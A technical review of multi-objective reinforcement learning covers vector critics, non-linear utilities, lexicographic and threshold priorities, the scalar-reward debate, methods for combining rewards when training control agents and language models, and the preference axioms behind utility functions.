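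| Method | Average rank, hypervolume | Average rank, expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scalarization | 4.25 | 3.88 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| New utility, simpler update | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| New utility, full update | 1.75 | 3.12 |

The lead in hypervolume is clear, but the 95% intervals for expected utility all overlap. On eight tasks with continuous actions, Kubo and colleagues tested only the simpler update, because the full one is harder to keep stable there. It tied with the rival method COLA on hypervolume and scored slightly lower on expected utility. Among agents that also learn a model of their environment, it had an average rank of 1.25 on both measures, compared with 1.75 for its linear counterpart and 3.00 for GPI-PD, which builds on generalized policy improvement. These ranks don't show how large the differences between the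 methods were.

### Utility of the average and average utility

Now suppose that the robot can't choose between food and water. A sealed crate replaces the feeder and the tap, and it is equally likely to contain (10, 0) or (0, 10). The shed still provides a certain (4, 4), and utility is still the smaller of the two amounts.

| | Shed | Crate |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | (4, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Utility of the average return | 4 | 5 |
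| Average of the utilities | 4 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes $U(\mathbb{E}[G])$, the utility of its average total return $G$, opens the crate, while an agent that maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$, the average utility of each outcome, goes to the shed. When $U$ is a weighted sum, the two quantities are always equal, so ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need to distinguish them.

*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of when each is appropriate. A delivery company that makes many trips cares about average time and average fuel use. A patient weighing a treatment's benefits against its side effects cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. Our robot's owner is in the patient's position, because water left over from Tuesday doesn't help on a dry Monday. The policy that Kubo and colleagues train maximizes the utility of the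 average, so on this measure it would be wrong for the owner, even if it covers the front well.

More accurate critics wouldn't solve the owner's problem, because the food and water critics are both already correct to value the crate at 5. They would give the same values to a crate that is equally likely to contain (10, 10) or nothing, although that crate's average utility is 5 and the first one's is 0. The two crates differ only in which rewards arrive together, and that information is lost when each reward is averaged separately.

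### When the best action depends on the past

A non-linear utility also makes the robot's history matter. Suppose the robot is at a fork late in the day, with 5 units of food on one side and 3 of water on the other. If it has already collected 6 units of food and no water, taking the water raises its utility from 0 to 3 and taking the food adds nothing. If it has collected 6 units of water and no food, it should take the food. Its position is the same in both cases, so no policy based on position alone can choose correctly in both.

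The agent therefore has to choose the action with the highest

$$U\big(P + \gamma^t\,Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $P$ is the vector of discounted rewards it has collected so far, $t$ is the number of steps it has taken, and $Q(s,a)$ is the vector of its critics' estimates. If $U$ is a weighted sum, $P$ adds the same amount to every action's score and drops out. Otherwise $P$ has to be part of the state. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* adds that the state must include the time as well, because discounting determines how much the remaining rewards can change the total. This is expensive. A robot that tracks between 0 and 20 whole units of food and of water needs 21 × 21 = 441 copies of every position, before it counts the time.

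### Value function interference

Even with the larger state, an agent that should maximize average utility can choose the wrong action if its critics learn only the average return for each objective. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* calls this *value function interference* and demonstrates it with three objectives, where utility is twice the first return minus the product of the other two.

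| Return | Utility |
|---|---|
| (7, −1, −5) | 9 |
| (7, −5, −1) | 9 |
| Average of those two: (7, −3, −3) | 5 |
| Alternative: (8, −3, −3) | 7 |

One action leads at random to either of the first two returns, so its utility is always 9. But the critics learn the average of the two returns, which has a utility of 5, so the agent picks the alternative. In the experiment, all but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less ended with this mistake. Very high learning rates avoided it because they kept the estimates close to the latest outcome instead of the average, but such rates are unlikely to work in larger random environments.

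The same error can arise even in a deterministic environment. In another version, the first action leads to a second choice between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). These are equally good, so a standard agent picks at random, and the critics again learn the average for the earlier step. A single-reward agent can break ties at random without harm because tied actions have the same value.

A fixed rule for ties reduced the number of trials that ended with the wrong policy by 1,493, almost 30% of all trials. The rule's bias towards the correct first action accounted for only 108 of these. Some failures remained, probably because the agent's preferred action kept changing while its estimates settled. Lowering the first entry of one tied return by 0.0001 produced the best policy in almost every trial. Deep networks change their preferred actions often, so they may be especially prone to interference,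 though these experiments used only tabular agents.

One remedy is to learn the whole distribution of vector returns and average their utilities. The agent would then learn that the two returns are equally likely and correctly give the action a utility of 9. Another remedy is to turn the utility into a single reward, given as the total accumulates. In the yard without discounting, this reward could be the change in the smaller of the two amounts. A robot that eats 4 units and then drinks 4 units would get 0 for the food and 4 for the water. These rewards add up to the day's utility, so an ordinary critic can learn the right value if the state records what the robot has collected. But the agent no longer has separate estimates for food and water, so it can't adapt to a new utility without relearning.

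### Strict priorities

Some designers want an agent that will not give up any safety, however much food it would gain. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) develops agents that maximize the first reward, then maximize the second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

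Learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so a strict rule would give the second critic hardly any influence. Skalse and colleagues therefore keep every action whose estimated value is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best before consulting the next critic.

| Route | Safety critic | Food critic |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | 10.0 | 1 |
| Along the hedge | 9.9 | 8 |
| Across the road | 5.0 | 50 |

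The robot takes the long path with a tolerance of 0.05 and goes along the hedge with 0.2. No amount of food would make it cross the road at either tolerance.

The critics' training follows the same order. If $\Delta_i(s')$ is the set of actions that remain after the higher-priority critics have removed theirs, critic $i$ learns by

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[\,r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big]$$

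The food critic therefore assigns value only to meals the robot can reach by acceptably safe actions, whereas a local-greedy food critic would also include the meals across the road.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such agents converge to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and standard conditions on discounting and learning rates hold. The tolerance must also be smaller than the gaps between actions' true values, which a designer usually can't check in advance. With a larger tolerance, the eventual loss on each of the first two objectives is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a loss of 10, because small losses at each step can add up.

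The more common method is to maximize reward subject to a limit on cost, which requires the designer to know what level of safety is achievable. An agent that prioritizes safety instead aims for as much safety as possible, though it is not guaranteed to be safe while it is still learning. The experiments show that this priority can leave an agent with no reward. On a grid with unsafe squares and random pushes, the safest agent, a lexicographic deep Q-network, earned none. Two lexicographic actor-critic agents were less safe but earned more reward than any of the constrained methods.

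In a simulated traffic intersection, every method had about as many collisions as a random agent, although the lexicographic agents got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but a designer who put safety first might prefer a car that stayed still.

### Thresholds and overestimation

A threshold is a milder kind of priority. The submarine in the treasure problem might maximize treasure as long as its time score is at least −13, and otherwise maximize the time score. This suits an owner who needs the submarine back by a deadline and doesn't care how early it returns.

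Thresholds make small errors in the critics more harmful. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* tests this by adding errors to the known values of the ten treasure policies. One policy has a treasure value of 18.5 and a time score of −14, so it misses the deadline and ranks eighth. If every estimate is too high by 2.5, the policy appears to meet the deadline and ranks first. The same error does not change the ranking under a weighted sum, because it raises every policy's score equally. When the errors differed between policies, weighted sums also led to mistakes, but thresholds led to more of them and lost more utility.

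These tests involved no learning, but they are a reason for caution about combining thresholds with local-greedy critics, whose estimates are often too high.

### Soft maximin

The best-worst-case rule can stop an agent from doing anything useful if every action carries a small cost. Ben Smith, Roland Pihlakas and Robert Klassert have proposed softer versions, which they call soft maximin. Each objective's value passes through a curve that flattens for gains and falls ever more steeply for losses, and the agent adds the results. One such curve is

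$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+x) & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

A constructed choice shows the difference.

| Option | Task value | Safety value | Sum | Worst value | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work fast | 10 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −16.7 |
| Work carefully | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum favours fast work, the worst-case rule favours doing nothing, and soft maximin favours careful work. In a toy problem about carrying breakable bottles, an agent with a soft trade-off learned the task faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold before it considered performance.

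Like the weighted sum, soft maximin depends on units. If the safety units were half as large, careful work would have a safety value of −1 and a total of −0.62, and the agent would do nothing. Smith and his colleagues acknowledge that calibrating the scales is an open problem.

The result also depends on where the designer applies the curve. Applying it to the critics' values means applying it to averages. The −0.5 for careful work might stand for a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 5. Applying the curve before averaging would then give a safety score of −14.7 instead of −0.65, and the agent would do nothing. Applying the curve to the reward at every step prevents good steps from hiding bad ones, but agents trained this way learn more slowly.

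### The dispute over scalar rewards

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize a scalar reward, a single number at each step. It argues that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and that a method for the general problem will also solve special cases such as multi-objective learning. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had told them more bluntly in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

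The longer reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), reverses the argument about generality by noting that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so the vector case is the general one. It also points to trade-offs on concave parts of the Pareto front, which weighted sums miss, and to strict priorities, which no scalar utility can represent.

No utility function can rank all pairs of real numbers by safety first and food second. Suppose one did, and call it $u$. For every safety level $x$, $u(x,1)$ would be higher than $u(x,0)$, so there would be a fraction between them. Different safety levels would need different fractions, but there are more real numbers than fractions. The proof depends on safety varying continuously. If safety comes in whole units and food never exceeds 100, a weight of 101 on safety gives the same ranking as a strict priority. The weight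 needed depends on what the environment makes possible, which makes it hard for a designer to choose.

The dents are a problem for weighted sums, but not for every scalar reward. A designer can reward the robot with the smaller of its two totals at the end of the day, and it will go to the shed. Vamplew and colleagues accept this in their forum post but describe three drawbacks. The agent gets no feedback until the end, it needs its past rewards as part of the state, and it can maximize the average utility but not the utility of the average. The first is avoidable, since a designer can reward changes in utility along the way. The second applies to vector methods as well, so only the third is a difference in what the two kinds of agent can express.

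Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, raised a different objection to multi-objective proposals. He argued that an agent that computes a vector of values $V$ and then applies a function $S$ to it is doing ordinary single-objective learning with the objective $S(V)$. Smith and his colleagues replied that their agents combine the values when they select an action, not in the reward they learn from, and that whether to call this single-objective or multi-objective is partly a matter of semantics.

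For a fixed $S$, Byrnes is right that a single function ranks the options. But the agent may still not be a unified maximizer, because that function need not be an *expected* utility. Suppose an agent applies its utility function to the average outcome. It ranks a sure (4, 4) above a sure (10, 0) and above a sure (0, 10), yet it ranks the crate, which contains one or the other with equal probability, above (4, 4). No expected utility function can produce this ranking, because an expected utility function values a fair lottery at the average of its two prizes' values, and both prizes are worth less than (4, 4). Such an agent can also abandon its own plans. If it tosses a coin to choose between the feeder and the tap and the result is the feeder, going there is now worth 0 and another toss is worth 5. An agent that re-evaluated its options after every toss would keep tossing and never go to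 either.

In practice, the case for vectors is mostly about flexibility. Byrnes himself favours them because people can inspect $V$ and change $S$ while the agent is running. Vamplew and colleagues describe an automated factory in which a parrot gets loose. A system with separate estimates for animal safety, human safety and production could recognize that it had never faced this trade-off, and then shut down or ask a person. The argument concerns future systems, and nobody in the exchange tested it.

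Practical evidence is limited on both sides. In their own work on avoiding side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that on some problems a single-objective agent needed much more tuning than a multi-objective one to reach a safe policy. They concede that multi-objective learning generally needs more computation, especially with many objectives, and that its algorithms are less mature. In early 2022 they estimated that multi-objective work made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research.

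## Training one policy from several critics

Most of the robots described so far use their critics whenever they choose an action. An actor-critic agent instead uses its critics to train an actor, which can then choose actions without them. If the yard robot worked this way, its owner could erase the food and water critics after training and the robot would still walk to the same places.

### From component values to one update

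Suppose the robot's actor gives each action a probability, and the robot has just tried walking to the tap. The *advantage* of that action for one component is how much better it turned out, for that component, than the robot's usual behaviour from the same state. A simple estimate uses one step of experience:

$$A_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and invented values, the calculation looks like this.

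| | Food | Water | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the step | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value after the step | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Advantage | −1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The actor's parameters $\theta$ then change by

$$\Delta\theta = \beta \sum_i w_i A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\beta$ is a step size and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes the action more likely. With equal weights the total is 0.4, so the robot becomes slightly more likely to walk to the tap. If the owner had doubled the weight on food, the total would be −0.8 and the robot would become less likely to do so.

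The two components push the actor in opposite directions here, which researchers call a gradient conflict. The actor stores only the outcome of this conflict, a slightly higher probability of walking to the tap. Changing the water critic now would affect the actor's next training step but not the robot's next action.

If the critics are accurate and every operation is a weighted sum, adding rewards, adding advantages and adding gradients all produce the same expected update. The methods below differ because they apply a non-linear operation before or after the addition, such as a limit on the size of a change, or because their critics are still learning.

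### SAC-D

MacGlashan's team built SAC-D by splitting the critic of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the thrust of an engine. The critic has one output per reward component, as in the team's general recipe. SAC adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward so that the actor keeps exploring, and SAC-D treats this bonus as another component with its own value estimate.

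This simple version did significantly worse than SAC, so MacGlashan and colleagues made two changes. One concerns SAC's twin critic networks. SAC uses the lower of their two estimates. Suppose one network predicts 5 for food and 2 for water, and the other predicts 3 for food and 5 for water. Taking the lower value for each component gives 3 + 2 = 5, which is less than either network's total. SAC-D instead uses all the predictions from the network with the lower total, which here is the first (5 + 2 = 7).

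The other change uses a method called CAGrad to handle conflicts in the critic's shared layers. It replaces the average of the components' gradients with a step that favours the component whose prediction would otherwise improve least.

The team compared the versions on eight simulated control tasks using SAC's published settings. With both changes, SAC-D scored slightly higher than SAC overall, but its scores varied more. It did significantly better on a walking task with obstacles. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, SAC-D without CAGrad did worse than every other version. Ant episodes seldom end early, and the rare early endings caused large value errors and severe gradient conflicts. The team wanted a more informative critic without lowering performance, and they make no strong claim about when splitting improves scores.

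### Measuring a component's influence

The introduction described influence as the change in the agent's best action when one component is missing. SAC-D approximates it with the slopes of the value estimates at the actor's current action $\bar a$:

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \big\rVert$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the weighted sum without component $i$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. Dividing by the total over all components gives each one's fractional influence. Since the two sums differ only by $w_iQ_i$, the formula reduces to $\lambda\,|w_i|\,\lVert\nabla_a Q_i\rVert$. A component's influence is its weight times how steeply its own value changes with the action. Two components with large, equal and opposite weighted gradients both get a high score, even though removing both would leave the actor's update direction unchanged.

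In one run of the obstacle task, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling at almost every step. The penalty had more influence when the walker was about to fall into a pit, and when it got stuck at an obstacle and stood still. In Lunar Lander, the penalty for crashing had a large influence early in training and a smaller one later, while the reward for landing hardly mattered at first. Several reward components never had much influence, so the designers might have been able to drop them.

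MacGlashan and colleagues also used the separate values to find and fix specific faults:

- The Lunar Lander agent's predictions for the landing reward went flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it pays this reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. Adding a timer to the observations made the predictions more accurate.
- The agent sometimes predicted a positive return from crashing, although that component is never positive. Forcing the estimate to stay negative made it easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings.
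- On the obstacle task, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, and the walker learned to stand still. The team started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten trials, the walker made significantly more forward progress early on.

These are demonstrations on familiar tasks that SAC-D eventually solves without such help.

### Opposing gradients

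Objectives can often conflict while an actor is learning. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that the objectives' gradients opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps on simulated control tasks, and that adding the advantages together early removed 60% to 65% of their combined size. This cancellation isn't necessarily harmful. If an action gains 5 units of food and loses 5 of water, and the owner weights them equally, the actor has no reason to change.

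D³PO trains one policy that takes the user's preference weights as an input. Its critic has one output per objective and also takes the weights as an input, because they affect how the policy behaves and therefore its future rewards. D³PO builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change on one batch of experience. With a typical limit of 20%, once an action has become 20% more likely, a positive advantage stops raising its probability. Most methods for several objectives add the advantages before applying this limit, but D³PO applies it to each objective separately and then adds the results.

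In a constructed example, an action has an advantage of +5 for food and −4 for water, and both weights are 1.

| Change in the action's probability so far | Push if advantages are added first | Push if each is limited separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| 30% more likely | 0 | −4 |
| 30% less likely | +1 | +5 |

Once the action has become 30% more likely, the limit stops the food objective from raising its probability further, but doesn't stop the water objective from lowering it, so training makes the action less likely again. When objectives disagree, separate limits therefore pull the policy back towards its old behaviour.

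Ambadkar and colleagues report that a single D³PO network outperformed collections of 200 networks when experience was strictly limited. The method also has a training term that makes the policy behave differently under different preference weights, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the separate limits.

A conflict measure can also control how strictly training favours whichever objective is doing worst. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) uses a version of the smooth Tchebycheff function, which the previous section applied to Pareto fronts. Suppose food has reached 0.9 on a normalized scale and water only 0.3, with equal weights and an ideal value of 1.1. Water gets about 95% of the gradient when the smoothing parameter is 0.1, but only about 57% when it is 1. The paper's method, PASTA, lowers the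 parameter as training progresses but raises it again when the objectives' gradients conflict. In the main test, a ground robot must search an area quickly while limiting its exposure, as it might when monitoring wildlife.

### Whether separate critics learn better

If the actor uses only the weighted sum, a designer could train one critic on the total instead. Two experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on how much this would lose.

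In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on long household tasks such as loading a dishwasher. Each task has a list of subgoals, and the critic estimates a value for every subgoal at every step. The usual alternative gives the policy one subgoal at a time, which can make it short-sighted. A robot that only has to pick up a cup may grip it in a way that makes it hard to put in the rack. VADAR trains the actor on a weighted sum of the values of later subgoals, with weights that depend on what the robot has completed. The finished policy doesn't need to be given the current subgoal.

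VADAR was the only method to master the dishwasher task, and on a task about soaking a pan it had nearly twice the success rate of the best alternative. The team then varied how the critics and the actor learned:

- When the actor learned only from the value of the current subgoal, VADAR did no better than methods that handle one subgoal at a time.
- When all the subgoal critics learned but the actor used only the value of the final goal, the agent still did much better on the long kitchen tasks than one whose critic had learned only from the final goal. On several tasks it came close to full VADAR.
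- When the team added the subgoal rewards together and trained a single critic on the total, the agent failed to learn the harder kitchen tasks and learned more slowly elsewhere.

The last of these versions is equivalent to VADAR in theory when the weights are fixed, so the difference probably comes from learning. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a critic can learn to predict nearby subgoals early and that the shared layers then reuse those features to predict the final goal.

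*Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found no benefit from separate estimates. It compared a critic that predicts each reward component separately with one that predicts only the weighted total. The two performed almost identically across seven simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, and the result held for two kinds of network. Having the critic predict a probability distribution over possible returns, instead of just the average, did matter.

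The two results are compatible. Momba's tasks have two or three objectives, such as speed and energy use, and give feedback on each at every step. In VADAR's tasks, the rewards for different subgoals arrive at very different times, so some are much easier to learn than others. Štafa's team also used only linear weights.

### When critics also choose the action

Critics can still help choose actions after training. In best-of-N sampling, the actor proposes several actions and the agent takes the one with the highest combined value. Planning and search programs similarly use critics to score possible futures.

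Saxena and colleagues tested this with a fixed policy trained to imitate demonstrations. The policy proposed four short action sequences at a time, and the critic selected one.

| Task | Policy alone | Critic trained on the final goal | VADAR's subgoal critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging tea | 23% | 23% | 55% |
| Hanging a tool | 32% | 44% | 77% |

The policy was the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from how its proposals were chosen. The gains were smaller on the pan-soaking task. The robot also needed information about which subgoals it had completed, which the ordinary VADAR policy doesn't need.

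An agent like this has an arbiter again. If the yard robot's actor proposes the feeder, the shed and the tap, and the robot adds its critics' values to choose among them, an error in the water critic can change its next action. The problems with scale from the section on arbiters also return, although the robot can choose only from what the actor proposes.

### Language models: several rewards and no critic

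Developers often train language models on several rewards, such as rewards for being helpful, being safe, or answering correctly in few words. Many current methods have no learned critic, so the models they train don't have several value functions. A reward model may score the finished response, but it doesn't estimate how much reward is still to come at each point in the text.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, give the advantage of response $j$ as

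$$\hat A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The group's average does the job that a critic's prediction would otherwise do.

Adding the rewards before normalizing them can lose information. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The first response gets 0 on both. If the second gets 1 on only one reward, the totals are (0, 1). If it gets 1 on both, the totals are (0, 2). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into advantages of (−1, 1), so the model learns no more from a response that meets both requirements than from one that meets only one.

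GDPO, a 2026 method, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. The first case still gives (−1, 1), because a reward contributes nothing when the responses tie on it. The second gives (−2, 2), so the two cases now differ. But in the version that Liang's team describes, GDPO then normalizes the sum within the group, which makes the cases identical again when there are only two responses.

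In larger groups, some information remains after the last step. In this constructed group, three responses each meet one requirement, but only response A is correct.

| Response | Correct | Short | Advantage from the total | Advantage under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.72 |

GDPO gives A a higher advantage because fewer responses in the group were correct than short. If most had been correct and only one short, the short response would have received the higher advantage. As with variance voting, how much one objective counts relative to another depends on what else is in the comparison.

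### Reconciling rewards in the gradient

ORPG computes a separate gradient for each reward and combines the gradients according to how well they agree. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on two pairs of objectives, with different rules for handling conflict.

For mathematics, a correct answer takes priority over a short one. If the correctness gradient is (1, 0) and the brevity gradient is (−1, 1), their sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on correctness. ORPG removes the part of the brevity gradient that opposes correctness, leaving (0, 1), and then adds the correctness gradient to get (1, 1). Helpfulness and safety have equal priority, so ORPG adjusts both gradients this way.

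ORPG also rebalances gradients that agree. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other, a plain sum mostly follows the longer one. ORPG moves the ratio towards 3 to 1, and the more closely the gradients align, the closer it gets. It keeps the overall length of the step the same.

The experiments started from a language model with four billion parameters. Automated reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. The figures below for those two scores are averages over three sets of prompts, and the figures for mathematics are averages over five benchmarks.

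| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Maths accuracy | Tokens per maths answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 | 59.3% | 1,392 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 | 66.7% | 2,554 |

Before training, the model scored about 65.6% in mathematics and used about 3,165 tokens per answer. GRPO and GDPO shortened its answers the most but made it less accurate, while ORPG shortened them less and made it more accurate. Part of this advantage may come from ORPG comparing lengths only among correct answers, so that a wrong answer gets no credit for being short. Adding the two rewards with equal weights gives a short wrong answer as much credit as a long correct one.

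Most of the improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed. Removing that step lowered helpfulness to 5.21 and harmlessness to 6.71, while removing the rule for conflicts lowered them only to 5.56 and 6.86. The two gradients mostly pointed in compatible directions during training, and Fang and colleagues recorded no conflicts in the versions without rebalancing. D³PO's control tasks produced conflicts in a third to a half of training steps, so how often objectives conflict probably depends heavily on the task and the method.

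### Mixing policies instead of rewards

All these methods end with one policy. PRISM, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, keeps several. It trains a sub-policy for each reward and one more that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. All the sub-policies run on the same language model, each with its own learned prefix. To choose the next token, a word or part of a word, PRISM combines the scores that the sub-policies give to each candidate:

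$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k - \gamma z_{\text{fail}}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so adding scores multiplies the probabilities and subtracting them divides. Suppose there are two rewards and every weight is 1. A token with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001 under the two reward policies, and 0.1 under the failure policy, gets 0.5 × 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005. A token with a probability of 0.1 under all three gets 0.1, so it is 20 times as likely as the first. A reward policy can therefore nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability.

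Liang's team trained three small models on science questions, with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. The scores are averages across two benchmarks of accuracy, format compliance, and the share of answers that achieved both.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 41.4 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| GDPO | 45.0 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
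| PRISM | 62.7 | 71.3 | 69.3 |

The middle PRISM score looks like a mistake, because the separate accuracy and format results in the same table average to about 65.9. Using that figure would cut PRISM's lead on that model from 8.0 points to 2.6. PRISM's large lead on the DeepSeek model comes mostly from format. On the harder benchmark, PRISM followed the format in 81% of answers, compared with 26% for GDPO, but accuracy differed less, at 33% and 28%. GDPO scored clearly higher than the plain sum on only one of the three models.

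A user can change PRISM's weights without retraining, which may change the next token. The components therefore remain active while the model is writing, although they are policies, not critics. Their training isn't fully separate, because every reward's sub-policy updates the shared language model, where their gradients can still conflict.

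## Telling one maximizer from several agents

A robot with a food critic and a water critic may be one decision-maker or two, and we can't tell which from the number of critics. One test checks whether the whole robot's choices fit a single utility function. Another checks whether each part pursues a goal of its own. The results can differ, because a robot made only of passive predictors can keep reversing its own plans, while modules that have different goals can together make consistent choices.

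### Four conditions on preferences

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can represent. The preferences have to cover lotteries, such as a crate with an even chance of holding food or water, as well as certain outcomes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the four conditions, or axioms, to agents whose outcomes are histories, meaning complete records of what the agent observed and did:

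- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, then at some odds a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

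An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function $u$ that assigns a number to every history, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average $u$. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

Independence is the least obvious condition. Suppose the robot prefers the feeder to the tap. It must also prefer a coin that sends it to the feeder on heads and the shed on tails to a coin that sends it to the tap on heads and the shed on tails. If the coin lands on tails, the choice of coin made no difference, and if it lands on heads, the feeder is better. (The condition with a similar name in the section on arbiters concerned which actions are available, not lotteries.)

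Completeness rules out preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who holds that a reward signal can express every goal has to deny that any options are incomparable.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked how a group's preferences must relate to its members' preferences if both satisfy these axioms. His theorem applies equally well to a robot and its critics. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the premises:

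1. Each critic's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms.
2. The whole robot's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every critic is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the robot. This is called Pareto indifference.
4. All the rankings use the same probabilities.

It follows that the robot's value for any lottery $p$ is a weighted sum of its critics' values, plus a constant:

$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i\,V_i(p)$$

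Pareto indifference implies that the robot's value can depend only on its critics' values. The other premises imply that the value of an even mixture of two lotteries is the average of their values, both for each critic and for the robot. The rule that turns the critics' values into the robot's value must therefore preserve averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

The weights are the same in every situation, but the theorem doesn't determine what they are. A weight can even be negative, in which case the robot's value falls when that critic's value rises. A stronger premise rules out negative weights by requiring the robot to prefer any option that some critic prefers and none ranks lower. Someone still has to choose the weights, which set how much water a unit of food is worth.

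A designer can also use the result to identify a unified maximizer. If the weights are fixed, the critics share a discount factor, and each correctly values what the whole robot will do, the weighted sum of their values is the expected return from the total reward, as we saw earlier. This is the expected value of one utility function, so a robot that maximizes it is a unified maximizer regardless of how many critics it has.

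But a unified maximizer doesn't have to use a weighted sum. The owner who scores each day by the smaller of the robot's food and water totals can get average utilities of 5 and 0 from two crates that both critics value at 5. A robot that maximizes the owner's average utility satisfies the four axioms but violates Pareto indifference, and it is a single agent whose goal can't be calculated from its two critics' values.

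### From a utility function to a reward

Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always turn a utility function over histories into a reward for each step, by defining that reward as the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened to the robot, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step.

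For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It compares two futures, A and B, with the same two futures after some step $t$ has come first. In terms of utility,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The extra step may shrink the gap between the futures, but it can't reverse the gap or create one. (The axiom itself refers only to preferences between lotteries, so it doesn't assume a utility function.) They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward $r$ such that

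$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step $t$ and history $h$. The discount factor may vary from step to step, so the theorem covers games that end as well as tasks that continue.

The owner who cares about the smaller total violates the fifth axiom. To a robot that has collected nothing, drinking 3 units of water and eating 5 units of food are both worth 0, so the gap between them is 0. After a meal of 6 units, drinking is worth 3 and eating is still worth 0, so the gap is 3. No discount factor turns a gap of 0 into 3. The robot needs a record of what it has collected (see the section on weighted sums).

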